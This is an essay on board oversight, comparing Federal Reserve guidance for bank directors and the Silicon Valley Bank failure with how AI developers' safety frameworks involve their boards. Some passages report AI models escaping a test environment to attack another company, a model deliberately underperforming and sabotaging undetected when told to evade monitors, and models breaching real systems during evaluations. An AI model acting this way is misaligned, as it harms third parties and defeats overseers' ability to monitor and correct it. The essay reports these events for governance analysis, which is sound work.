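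A letter from 2000 on merchant banking shows how the Federal Reserve moved work from boards to managers. Merchant banking means buying stakes in companies in the hope of selling them at a profit. The letter had involved directors in day-to-day management, which the Federal Reserve proposed to leave to senior managers. Directors would still decide how much risk of this kind the bank should take. Where other letters gave a job to "the board and senior management", the staff planned to delete the reference to the board in most cases.

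In its February 2021 letter SR 21-4, the Federal Reserve announced that it had revised 12 of the 27 letters, made nine inactive and kept six unchanged. The law firm Davis Polk saw a "clear trend towards fewer tasks for the board" in *Federal Reserve finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance for large financial institutions* (2021). Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021) reported that the change to the handling of examiners' criticisms was still pending.

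On the same day the central bank issued SR 21-3, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021). It covers American bank and savings-and-loan holding companies with assets of at least $100 billion, twice the threshold in the 2017 draft. It also covers any other financial company that regulators have designated as important to the whole system, though there were none at the time. The American holding companies of foreign banks are exempt. An effective board, in this guidance, does five things:

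- It sets a clear strategy and a matching risk appetite, meaning the amount and types of risk the bank is willing to take.
- It tells senior managers what information it needs.
- It holds those managers accountable.
- It supports the independence and standing of the risk and internal audit staff.
- It keeps its own membership and structure suited to the bank.

In the full text, the Federal Reserve also expects directors to help set the agenda and seek information between meetings, including from staff below the chief executive's direct reports. They should read whistleblower reports, and they can talk to senior supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The chief executive can have both financial and nonfinancial targets, but the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit should have only nonfinancial ones. This is probably because someone who checks risk should not earn more when the bank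 takes more of it. The same rule would suit the head of safety at an AI developer.

Examiners give each large bank three ratings, for capital, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it), and governance and controls. The board's effectiveness is one element of the governance and controls rating. Examiners therefore judge a board from the evidence they gather about the whole bank, and the same rating can cover an ineffective board and a good audit department.

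The 2017 draft also suggested that boards could assess themselves and give examiners the results. The Federal Reserve estimated that this would take each bank 1,000 hours in the first year and 800 a year after that, even though the reform was meant to save directors' time. Mayer Brown reports that the final version dropped the idea because commenters had argued that sharing the results would make the self-assessments less valuable.

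### What Silicon Valley Bank's directors saw

Silicon Valley Bank came under the new guidance soon after the guidance appeared, because the bank's assets had roughly tripled in two years to more than $200 billion. Its customers were mostly venture-backed technology companies. The bank put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities, and customers withdrew about $42 billion in a day. Regulators closed it the next morning.

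The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later, under Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The first of the four causes it listed was that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks. According to the review's *Executive Summary*, the board lacked important information and did little about the information it had. Managers did not properly highlight the bank's liquidity problems in their updates to the directors until November 2022, although conditions had been getting worse for months. The board often treated examiners' criticisms as a compliance exercise. Through 2022, top managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, and not on any measure of risk.

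The board had also set limits on interest-rate risk, and the bank had breached its long-term limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank. Suppose a bank holds six-year bonds and assumes that deposits will stay for two years. If it changes the assumption to five years, the measured gap shrinks from four years to one, though its bonds and what it owes customers haven't changed.

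This case is awkward for defenders of process oversight, who want directors to set limits in advance and make managers ask before relaxing them. Managers at Silicon Valley Bank could change the measurement instead of relaxing the limit. Managers at an AI developer could do something similar by assuming that attackers will be less persistent or have worse tools, which would lower the model's measured risk without changing the board's limit. Directors can protect themselves by requiring approval for any change in the method or the limit, but they would then need someone to tell them which changes matter.

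Overload does not explain the failure very well. Directors may have had too many papers, but the review's main criticism was that the papers did not make the danger clear. A shorter agenda would have given directors more time to ask about liquidity without showing them that they needed to.

The Silicon Valley Bank case is also an imperfect test of the 2021 reform. The guidance had applied to the bank for about two years at most, and some of the problems were older. The guidance also described the right remedies, but the directors apparently did not follow it. Boards were supposed to demand better information, link pay to risk and protect the risk staff, yet the bank had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

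In May 2022, examiners told the bank that its board's oversight was not effective, and in August they gave its governance and controls a failing grade. By the time the bank failed, it had 31 open criticisms, about three times as many as similar banks. A Federal Reserve governor later concluded that "more findings do not equal better supervision".

### Whether the reform asked too little

Critics of lighter regulation can argue from the same events that boards already did too little before 2021, and that the Federal Reserve made this worse by telling directors that much of the detail was somebody else's job. Barr's review gives them some support. The fourth cause it listed was weaker rules for mid-sized banks and a change in supervisory policy that had encouraged examiners to be less assertive.

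Most of that criticism, though, concerned examiners and the rules on banks' finances, and little concerned the duties of directors. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the blog bankregblog, describes the review's conclusions about weakened supervision as its most interesting but also its "most nebulous". It is hard to prove that an examiner would have been tougher under a different policy.

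The Federal Reserve has since paid a consulting firm, Starling, for a second review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, summarised the first findings in September 2026. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, but held back because they thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to act wrongly. The firm did not think the 2018 law easing regulation had caused the delay.

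Starling's second set of findings has a different emphasis. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that supervisors had taken substantial action, but that this action failed because the central bank's Board in Washington and its regional banks shared the responsibility. Both accounts are mainly about supervisors, so neither establishes how much the directors were to blame.

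The consultants' independence is also in dispute. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in June, senators complained that the firm seemed closely connected to Randal Quarles, who had led the earlier deregulation and, according to Mayer Brown, the work on the board guidance. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first instalment as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. More useful evidence may follow, since several of the bank's independent directors talked to the firm, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. The Federal Reserve had not released the full report when Bowman first summarised it.

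The critics' argument is also weak because the 2021 letters did not end the old practice Tarullo had complained about, which was sending every criticism to the board. Silicon Valley Bank's directors were supposed to see all of the examiners' findings and still treated many of them as paperwork, so giving them more duties would probably have produced more paperwork.

A better criticism is that the Federal Reserve described a good board but did little to create one. It took some work away from directors and trusted them to use the time well. Its guidance sets no minimum hours, unlike Britain's Walker Review, and gives directors no staff of their own. Directors may hire outside advisers, but a board that does not know it has a problem is unlikely to do so.

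### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The guidance still seems to be in effect, since the Federal Reserve's page for SR 21-3 carried no notice of withdrawal in January 2026. But the rating that gives banks a reason to follow it now matters less. Banks need the status of "well managed" to make some acquisitions and enter some new businesses, and they used to lose that status if they got a failing grade on any of the three ratings. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed the test so that a bank with one grade of "Deficient-1", the milder of two failing grades, can keep the status if its other two grades are satisfactory.

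Silicon Valley Bank had that combination in August 2022. Its governance and controls were rated Deficient-1 and its capital and liquidity were rated satisfactory, so it would have counted as well managed under the new test seven months before it collapsed. Its finances looked sound partly because its governance was poor. Supporters of the change argue that a bank with sound finances should not lose the status over one weakness, which is a fair point about many banks but not about this one.

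New operating principles also direct examiners to focus on serious threats to a bank's safety rather than shortcomings in procedure or documentation, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). Guynn and Williams (2026) replaced the first version of these principles in April with the *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. Bowman has cut the supervision division by about 30%, according to Once.

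There is a decent case for the narrower focus. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that examiners of large banks look at forward-looking risks and the relevant financial indicators. But a failure of board oversight usually looks procedural until it does damage. In the summer of 2022, for example, an update to directors that played down liquidity looked like a flaw in a document.

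### What AI developers lack

The diagnosis applies to AI developers better than the remedy does. Their directors also depend on managers for information, and a system card is at least as hard for a generalist to read as a report on interest-rate risk. But the law gives these directors few specific duties to remove, and their overload comes mostly from the subject itself. Tarullo's warning is more useful for the future, because every proposal to make an AI board certify another test or sign another report will sound sensible on its own.

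Banks also have standard measures of risk. A director can compare a bank's capital, roughly the owners' money available to absorb losses, with a legal minimum and with a rival's figure. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank was able to change an assumption behind one of its risk measures. AI developers choose most of their own tests and decide what counts as a dangerous score, so their managers have many more assumptions to choose from than a bank's managers do, and directors have much less to compare the results with.

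The closest thing in banking to testing an AI model is probably checking a bank's own statistical models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. Regulators have long expected people who did not build a model to challenge it. They updated their advice in April 2026 in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. An AI company's board could ask for similar independent checks, but there is no long record of past catastrophes to check a forecast against, whereas a bank knows within a few years how many borrowers defaulted.

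The lack of examiners at AI companies is a bigger problem. When the Federal Reserve told bank directors to leave the details to managers, its own staff were still reading them, and some examiners work permanently at the largest banks. If an AI developer's directors delegate in the same way, there may be nobody independent of management who reads the details. The companies do work with outside testers and government bodies, but the White House accord is voluntary, and no examiner has a general right to visit and ask for documents. AI company directors also have no equivalent of a bank supervisor, who knows the bank and its competitors and whom a worried director can call.

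AI developers have no good substitute for capital rules either. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $10 billion in capital. If its directors approve loans that lose $4 billion, the owners absorb the loss, depositors still get their money, and the board has a chance to learn from the mistake. An AI developer can hold cash or insurance against lawsuits, but no reserve would undo the release of a model that helped someone start an epidemic. Its board therefore can't be wrong now and then as a bank's board can, and the Federal Reserve's fairly relaxed advice to directors would be riskier without the protections that banks have.

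AI developers could easily copy one of the Federal Reserve's newer measures. According to Once, the Fed's examination teams must now send the head of supervision a monthly list of every matter they were unsure whether to act on. An AI developer's testers could send such a list straight to the board's safety committee, so that directors could see which doubts kept recurring without having to understand every test. The list would help only if testers felt safe recording their doubts, and Starling found that the Fed's own examiners had not felt safe acting on theirs.

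## What AI companies' written rules ask of their boards

AI developers mostly write their own rules for their boards, whereas the Federal Reserve writes guidance for bank directors and its examiners check whether they follow it. The developers' rules appear in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. A framework usually names who makes each decision, so it is fairly good evidence of whether directors are supposed to check the process, judge the model themselves, or do neither.

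### Anthropic's directors hear after the decision

Anthropic's framework centres on the Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the risks of its models as a whole. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead, then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

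Directors therefore get good material, but they get it late. The internal criticism is probably the most useful part, because it can show a generalist director where the company's experts disagreed. But the policy does not require the chief executive to wait for the directors' reaction. The board could still use its ordinary legal powers to overrule the decision, though by then it might have to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

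Most of the board's other duties under the policy involve overseeing process. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and Anthropic must update the board on these reports every quarter, including those it could not substantiate. This is a good rule because managers could otherwise keep a complaint from the directors by rejecting it. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go straight to a director. The policy has no such provision for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision.

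The reporting channel also covers only breaches of the policy. If everyone follows the policy but an employee still thinks the model is dangerous, the employee has no breach to report and would have to hope that the directors read the internal criticism closely.

The board's largest routine power is to approve changes to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board consults the Trust before approving them. An early version of the policy apparently had the board approve the tests for dangerous abilities in advance, which is close to the kind of risk limit that defenders of process oversight want directors to set. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. In February 2026 it also dropped a commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It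 argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic's directors presumably approved both changes. The published change log records the changes and some of the reasons for them, but not whether any director objected. Outsiders can therefore see that the board can stop managers from loosening the policy and that the policy became looser in some respects, but they cannot tell how closely the directors examined the argument for the changes.

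### When the case for release depends on competitors

Under Anthropic's policy, directors usually hear about decisions afterwards, but the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models pose much of the same danger anyway.

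Suppose a new model would create a 2% chance of catastrophe if no similar model existed. If rivals already offer similar models, releasing it might raise the overall chance only from 2% to 2.2%. A company that would refuse to create a 2% risk might accept an increase of 0.2 percentage points. In such a case, Anthropic also has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its judgement, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

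This is a sensible decision to put to part-time directors. Experts have to estimate the two percentages, but it is a moral and commercial question whether a company may add to a danger because others are already creating it. A former finance chief may be as well placed to answer it as an engineer. Managers also have an interest in the answer, since the argument always favours going ahead. Every developer can use the same argument at once. If ten each accept an extra 0.2 percentage points of risk, they together add two points, though none has made a decision that looked large. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

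The weakness of this exception is that somebody has to decide whether the comparison with rivals played a "major role", and the policy gives the job of interpreting it to the Responsible Scaling Officer. So one of the two people whose decision the directors would check also seems to decide whether they get to check it. Directors who read the report afterwards could object that rivals had mattered more than managers admitted, but they would again be objecting after the decision had been made. It is also unclear whether the exception would cover a model released between two Risk Reports, since the directors' approval applies to the report.

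Even so, the exception is the closest Anthropic's policy comes to a rule that a hard decision must go to the directors. The law scholar Kevin Frazier did not think he had seen such a rule. The exception also goes beyond process oversight, because directors who have to approve a report need some view of their own about whether its conclusion is right. It is not clear from the policy whether they have ever had to approve one.

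### OpenAI's directors can reverse a decision

OpenAI gives its directors a stronger power and fewer regular duties. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, the chief executive makes the final decisions, including how much remaining risk to accept. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group.

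On paper, the rules provide for substantive oversight. The Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from management. The board can then reverse a decision or order a different course.

The part of OpenAI's framework that gives the board committee its powers does not list any documents that the committee must receive. Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on complaints and the internal criticism of each Risk Report. OpenAI's committee can ask for similar material, but only if its members know it exists. If two members of OpenAI's advisory group thought a test was worthless, the framework would not require anyone to tell the directors.

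Other documents add to the committee's powers. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The later agreement with California's attorney general extends this authority to models that meet OpenAI's own thresholds. Fortune reported that the agreement also lets the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attend every meeting of the business's board as an observer and see the information that board receives about safety decisions. These promises may matter more than the framework, because OpenAI can rewrite its framework when it likes but presumably could not drop a commitment to the attorney general without being challenged.

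The framework also predates OpenAI's present structure. It refers only to the board of directors, but since October 2025 the company has had one board for the Foundation and another for the business. The Foundation's board, which includes the committee, most likely holds the power to reverse a release. It would be better to settle this in writing before a launch is disputed.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in what happens when directors do nothing. Suppose a company plans twelve releases in a year and its directors have time to form a firm view on only four. Under OpenAI's rules, the other eight go ahead. If Anthropic's exception applied to all twelve, the other eight would have to wait until the directors said yes. Directors might well say yes without much thought, as boards usually do when a chief executive proposes something. But they would have to formally approve each release, and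 managers would have to prepare a case they expected the directors to accept.

OpenAI's managers also have more control over the rules. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, and management decides whether to adopt them. OpenAI presents material changes to a second document, written for regulators, to the committee "for oversight". This is less than the board approval Anthropic needs.

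### What OpenAI's committee did in the summer of 2026

The events of July to September 2026 were the hardest known test of these powers. After OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked the startup Hugging Face, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The statement is clear that the committee was involved, but in a review after the attack.

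On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules.

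Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported eleven days later that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. According to Fortune (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and disclosed that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

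These are among the most serious safety decisions that OpenAI is known to have made. Its two announcements about Astra, in August and September, don't mention the board or the committee, and neither does the summary it published on release day, *Safety overview* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the committee asked for the decisions to start and end the pause, approved them, or heard about them afterwards.

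The summary reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which a safety committee might have wanted to discuss. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than the older model to break safety restrictions, and judged its safeguards sufficient. The committee could have agreed, or asked for another month of tests. There seems to be no public case of it delaying or reversing a release.

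The delay to Astra does not prove good oversight. Managers might have chosen to delay on their own, a few weeks after their models had attacked another company, or they might have done so because they expected the committee to object. Distinguishing these explanations would require the committee's papers, or at least a statement from its chair.

OpenAI's rules were out of date by then. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, and no new version seems to have appeared before Astra did. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the type of training OpenAI had paused. The company was still working on a framework for this. That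 framework would be a natural place to give the committee a defined part in decisions about training, which the present rules mention much less than release.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported further incidents at OpenAI and a new internal process the company was introducing for reporting safety problems. Axios noted that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's policy would require prompt notice to its board if a staff report about such an event were substantiated as a breach with a material safety risk. There seems to be no public account of when either company's directors learned of these events.

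### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, mostly researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They gave each company a percentage score on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They supported each score with a quotation and their reasons. On board oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less.

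Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were in that last group. A score of 10% or less means that the framework contains little about the board. The directors could be doing more than it describes, but it gives the public almost nothing to hold them to. The boards of Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft also oversee many things besides AI, so a written duty to look at frontier risk might be more useful there than at a company that mainly sells AI.

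The scores are quite different on another criterion, whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%, and the rest, including OpenAI, apparently scored zero. OpenAI therefore described a board committee with strong powers but no senior officer responsible for keeping it informed. Anthropic described its officer in detail but gave its board much less to do. Each could improve by copying the other, and the study found that this holds more generally. A developer that took the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75% for governance, against a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, the unit that tests controls and reports to the board.

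The researchers checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality, and they accept that scoring involves some subjective judgement. OpenAI's 90% score therefore does not mean that its board is 90% of the way to good oversight. The attack on Hugging Face came seven months later, under the framework that had earned that score, so a high score guarantees little even if the researchers scored the document correctly.

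Parts of the comparison are also out of date. Anthropic's 25% score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. The new policy added the exception for arguments based on competitors, and a later revision let the Trust call for an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic would probably score higher on board oversight today, although the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the ordinary decisions. Google, Meta and xAI, but not Microsoft, have since agreed to a board-level committee under the White House accord.

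### What the European code asks for

The European Union asks for more than most companies have volunteered. Its Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing how they assess and reduce severe risks, and can give that responsibility to a board committee or another suitable independent body. That body should also receive assurance that the company's procedures are adequate. This is oversight of process, and a signatory can comply without asking any director to judge a model.

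OpenAI's response shows how a company can meet such a requirement with little change to its top-level governance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators in May 2026, identifies the company's Irish subsidiary as the legal provider of its most capable models in the EU and makes that subsidiary's board responsible for overseeing severe risk "for EU purposes". The document does not name the directors or describe any power to stop a release. The directors might be able to hold up a European launch, but a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, and most of the important training and testing happens before a model reaches the European market.

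California also gives these documents some legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, state law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The sum is trivial for these companies. The law may also encourage vague drafting, because a promise to give the board "visibility" is much harder to break than a promise that it will review every release. Anthropic deals with the California law in separate documents and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary, so the board's duties in that policy may not be enforceable through these fines.

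### Powers on paper

The written powers of OpenAI's committee were the same in August as in June, but the people it would have to ask for an overall view of the risk may have changed. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and named a head of safety to whom the leaders for each type of risk report. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now look after areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

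These documents are decent evidence of what directors are allowed to do, and they can show that a board has no defined role, but they cannot show that directors would use their powers or already have. When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's committee, he wrote that outsiders should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee has so far given outsiders very little to judge by that standard. OpenAI could easily change this by stating, with each major release, whether the committee reviewed it beforehand and whether the committee asked for changes.

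## Quarterly meetings and continuous model releases

A committee that can stop a release still has to act in time. Boards usually meet once a quarter, while the largest AI developers now release new models every few weeks. In 2026, Google announced four in seven weeks. The Google executive Koray Kavukcuoglu announced the first in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September. *Gemini 4 Carbon* followed on 28 October, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* on 12 November and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* on 18 November.

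### Releases beside a board calendar

AI developers don't publish the dates of their board meetings, so the table below assumes meetings 91 days apart. The July date comes from *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (Constellation Research, 2026). *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) places two other models in the last days of September. OpenAI's *Safety* news page gives the dates for GPT-6 Cyber and for the safety document on GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra* (Riley, 2026) gives the date for GPT-6.2.

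| Date in 2026 | Company | Release | Days to next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | | *Assumed quarterly meeting* | |
| 21 July | Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash Cyber | 85 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 41 |
| Late September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | about 16 |
| Late September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | about 16 |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, selected users | 14 |
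| 13 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, general release | 1 |
| 14 October | | *Assumed quarterly meeting* | |
| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | 79 |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, selected users | 77 |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | 69 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, general release | 64 |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 62 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 57 |
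| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 56 |

The table is incomplete, especially for Anthropic. It also omits Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released sometime between the July models and Argon.

On this calendar, the directors of Google's parent company would have met once during the seven weeks, the day after Argon's general release. Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon would all have come out before the directors met again. A different calendar would change the wait between each release and the next meeting, but no quarterly calendar can fit two meetings into 49 days. In 46% of quarterly calendars, no meeting would fall within that period.

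Kavukcuoglu introduced Carbon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities, but presented Neon largely as a cheaper way to get frontier-level coding and analysis. A board might sensibly spend an hour on Carbon and five minutes on Neon. But price is a poor guide to risk. Riley (2026) writes in *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon* that a cheaper model had reportedly overtaken Google's flagship six weeks after the flagship's announcement. If managers had sent the board only the most expensive models to review, it would not have seen Hydrogen.

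### The average wait

If a board meets every 91 days, a question that needs its attention and comes up on a random date will wait about 45 days on average. About two-thirds of such questions will wait more than a month. If directors must also receive papers a week before they meet, a question that comes up in the final week misses that meeting, and the average wait rises to about 52 days. Google's four announcements were about 16 days apart on average. At that pace, it would announce nearly three more models during a 45-day wait.

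Many boards meet more often than quarterly. Davis estimates eight to twelve meetings a year, which would cut the average wait to between 15 and 23 days if they were evenly spaced. But extra meetings tend to cluster around a crisis or a deal, which shortens the wait much less. A board that adds a call one week after each quarterly meeting meets eight times a year, but its average wait falls only to 39 days, because nearly all questions come up in the 84-day gaps.

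The assumption that events fall on random dates fits surprises better than launches. Managers know roughly when they want to launch a model and can arrange a board meeting beforehand if they want one, but they can't schedule a break-in or an alarming test result. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached the company's Critical level. If a board meets quarterly, there is a 70% chance that no meeting falls within a period that short.

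Releasing a model in stages gives directors a little more time. Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to everyone 13 days after announcing it for selected users, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* appeared 13 days after Carbon's announcement. A committee could hear what the early users found in that time, but a quarterly meeting would fall within it only one time in seven.

### What a release count misses

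Developers can change a model without giving it a new name. OpenAI published an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, and three weeks later it updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Neither update appears in the table. Both were public, but a company could also change a model without announcing it, and its directors would then depend on managers to tell them.

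Safeguards can change too. According to *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and a Month of AI Breakthroughs* (2026), Google planned to use early testers' feedback to revise Argon's guardrails before releasing it more widely. This is good practice, but it means a board paper written in September might have described safeguards that were out of date by October. Engineers might also loosen a filter after release because it blocks too many harmless requests from paying customers.

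New tools can matter as much as new models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced improvements in coding and computer use across ChatGPT Work, the coding agent Codex, and the developer API. A model that can operate a computer can do things it could not do in a plain chat window, so directors who approved the model for one use may not have considered the others.

The most serious omission is probably internal use. On the day Argon became generally available, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reported that Google's own engineers had raised the amount of code they submitted using AI agents by more than 35%. The Chrome browser team had used Argon to finish months of restructuring in weeks. Google's staff had therefore relied on the model before most customers could try it. If Argon had been inserting subtle flaws into code, the important decision would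 have been to give it to engineers, which had no public launch date.

### How often reports arrive

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. According to its policy, these reports do not accompany each new model, unlike system cards. Since July, each report has covered the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If reports are six months apart, a model that staff start using the day after one cut-off date might not appear in a report until about seven months later.

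Two rules are meant to prevent such delays for the most dangerous models. The company must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed. This second rule applies to the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own in a high-stakes setting or automating research.

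The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the model, and staff may have been using it for some time by then. If they start on 1 March and the company reaches its conclusion on 10 April, it has until 10 May to publish, ten weeks after the first use. The rule concerns publication, so it does not guarantee directors an earlier look. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed, because the policy commits Anthropic to briefing it regularly on training, tests and safeguards, though at no set interval.

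The next Risk Report must also revisit managers' decisions about internal use made between reports, and explain how they made each one and whether it still looks reasonable given anything learned since. Directors who read several of these accounts could begin to see whether managers are usually too optimistic, even if they could not have judged any one model themselves.

Reporting more often would shorten the delays, but it can make the reports worse. Anthropic's policy once required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its record of policy updates that it had completed one round three days late, and it then lengthened the interval to six months. The company argued that the shorter interval had led staff to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This argument is plausible, although Anthropic had an obvious reason to favour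 a longer interval after missing a deadline. Directors who demand monthly reports on everything may well get shallow reports.

### Evidence that boards can move faster

Anthropic's policy is also the best evidence that boards are not simply too slow to keep up with releases. The company issued version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and new versions on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July, at intervals of 27 to 43 days. The board must approve every change, and a board that met only quarterly would have met at most twice in those 134 days.

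Directors can approve several changes at one meeting, so the dates alone do not prove that they acted between meetings. But the April revision answered questions that readers raised about version 3.0 after its publication, so nobody could have finished it in February. The directors probably approved at least some of the five versions on a special call or by unanimous written consent, which Delaware law allows.

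However, the speed of an approval is weak evidence of how closely directors examined the change. Anthropic described the two changes of substance in version 3.1 as minor clarifications, which a director could approve by email. Some later changes mattered more. Version 3.2 gave the Trust new powers over external review, and version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who must see a fully unredacted Risk Report. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. If he is right, the board agreed too readily, and meeting more often would not have helped.

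### Ways to act between meetings

Directors can exercise some of their oversight between meetings by agreeing on thresholds in advance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing if it reached a level without the safeguards in place. Such a rule applies whether or not the board is meeting, but directors have to understand what they are agreeing to.

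Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research shows how hard it can be for directors to know what they are approving. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of past progress into one. Readers could take that to mean that AI's overall abilities improved twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Version 3.1 chose the first meaning, which is harder to reach because doubling researchers' output need not double progress. Under version 3.4, if progress stays at ten units a year but would have fallen to four without AI tools, the threshold is not crossed, even though AI has multiplied progress by two and a half. Anthropic chose this because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a constant rate does not show. The choice is defensible, but directors who approved "double the rate of progress" without asking about such cases would not have known what would cross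 the threshold.

A standing committee can deal with questions that no threshold covers. The average wait falls to about 15 days if it meets monthly and to three or four days if it meets weekly. Its members have to keep up with the company between meetings, so they would need much more time than an ordinary directorship takes.

A board could hold an urgent call within hours, but directors would have to be reachable, which is hard for someone running another company, and they would have to decide without the usual week to read papers. If only the chief executive can call a meeting, directors may learn of an emergency after managers have dealt with it. The board could let the head of safety, or any one director, call a meeting too.

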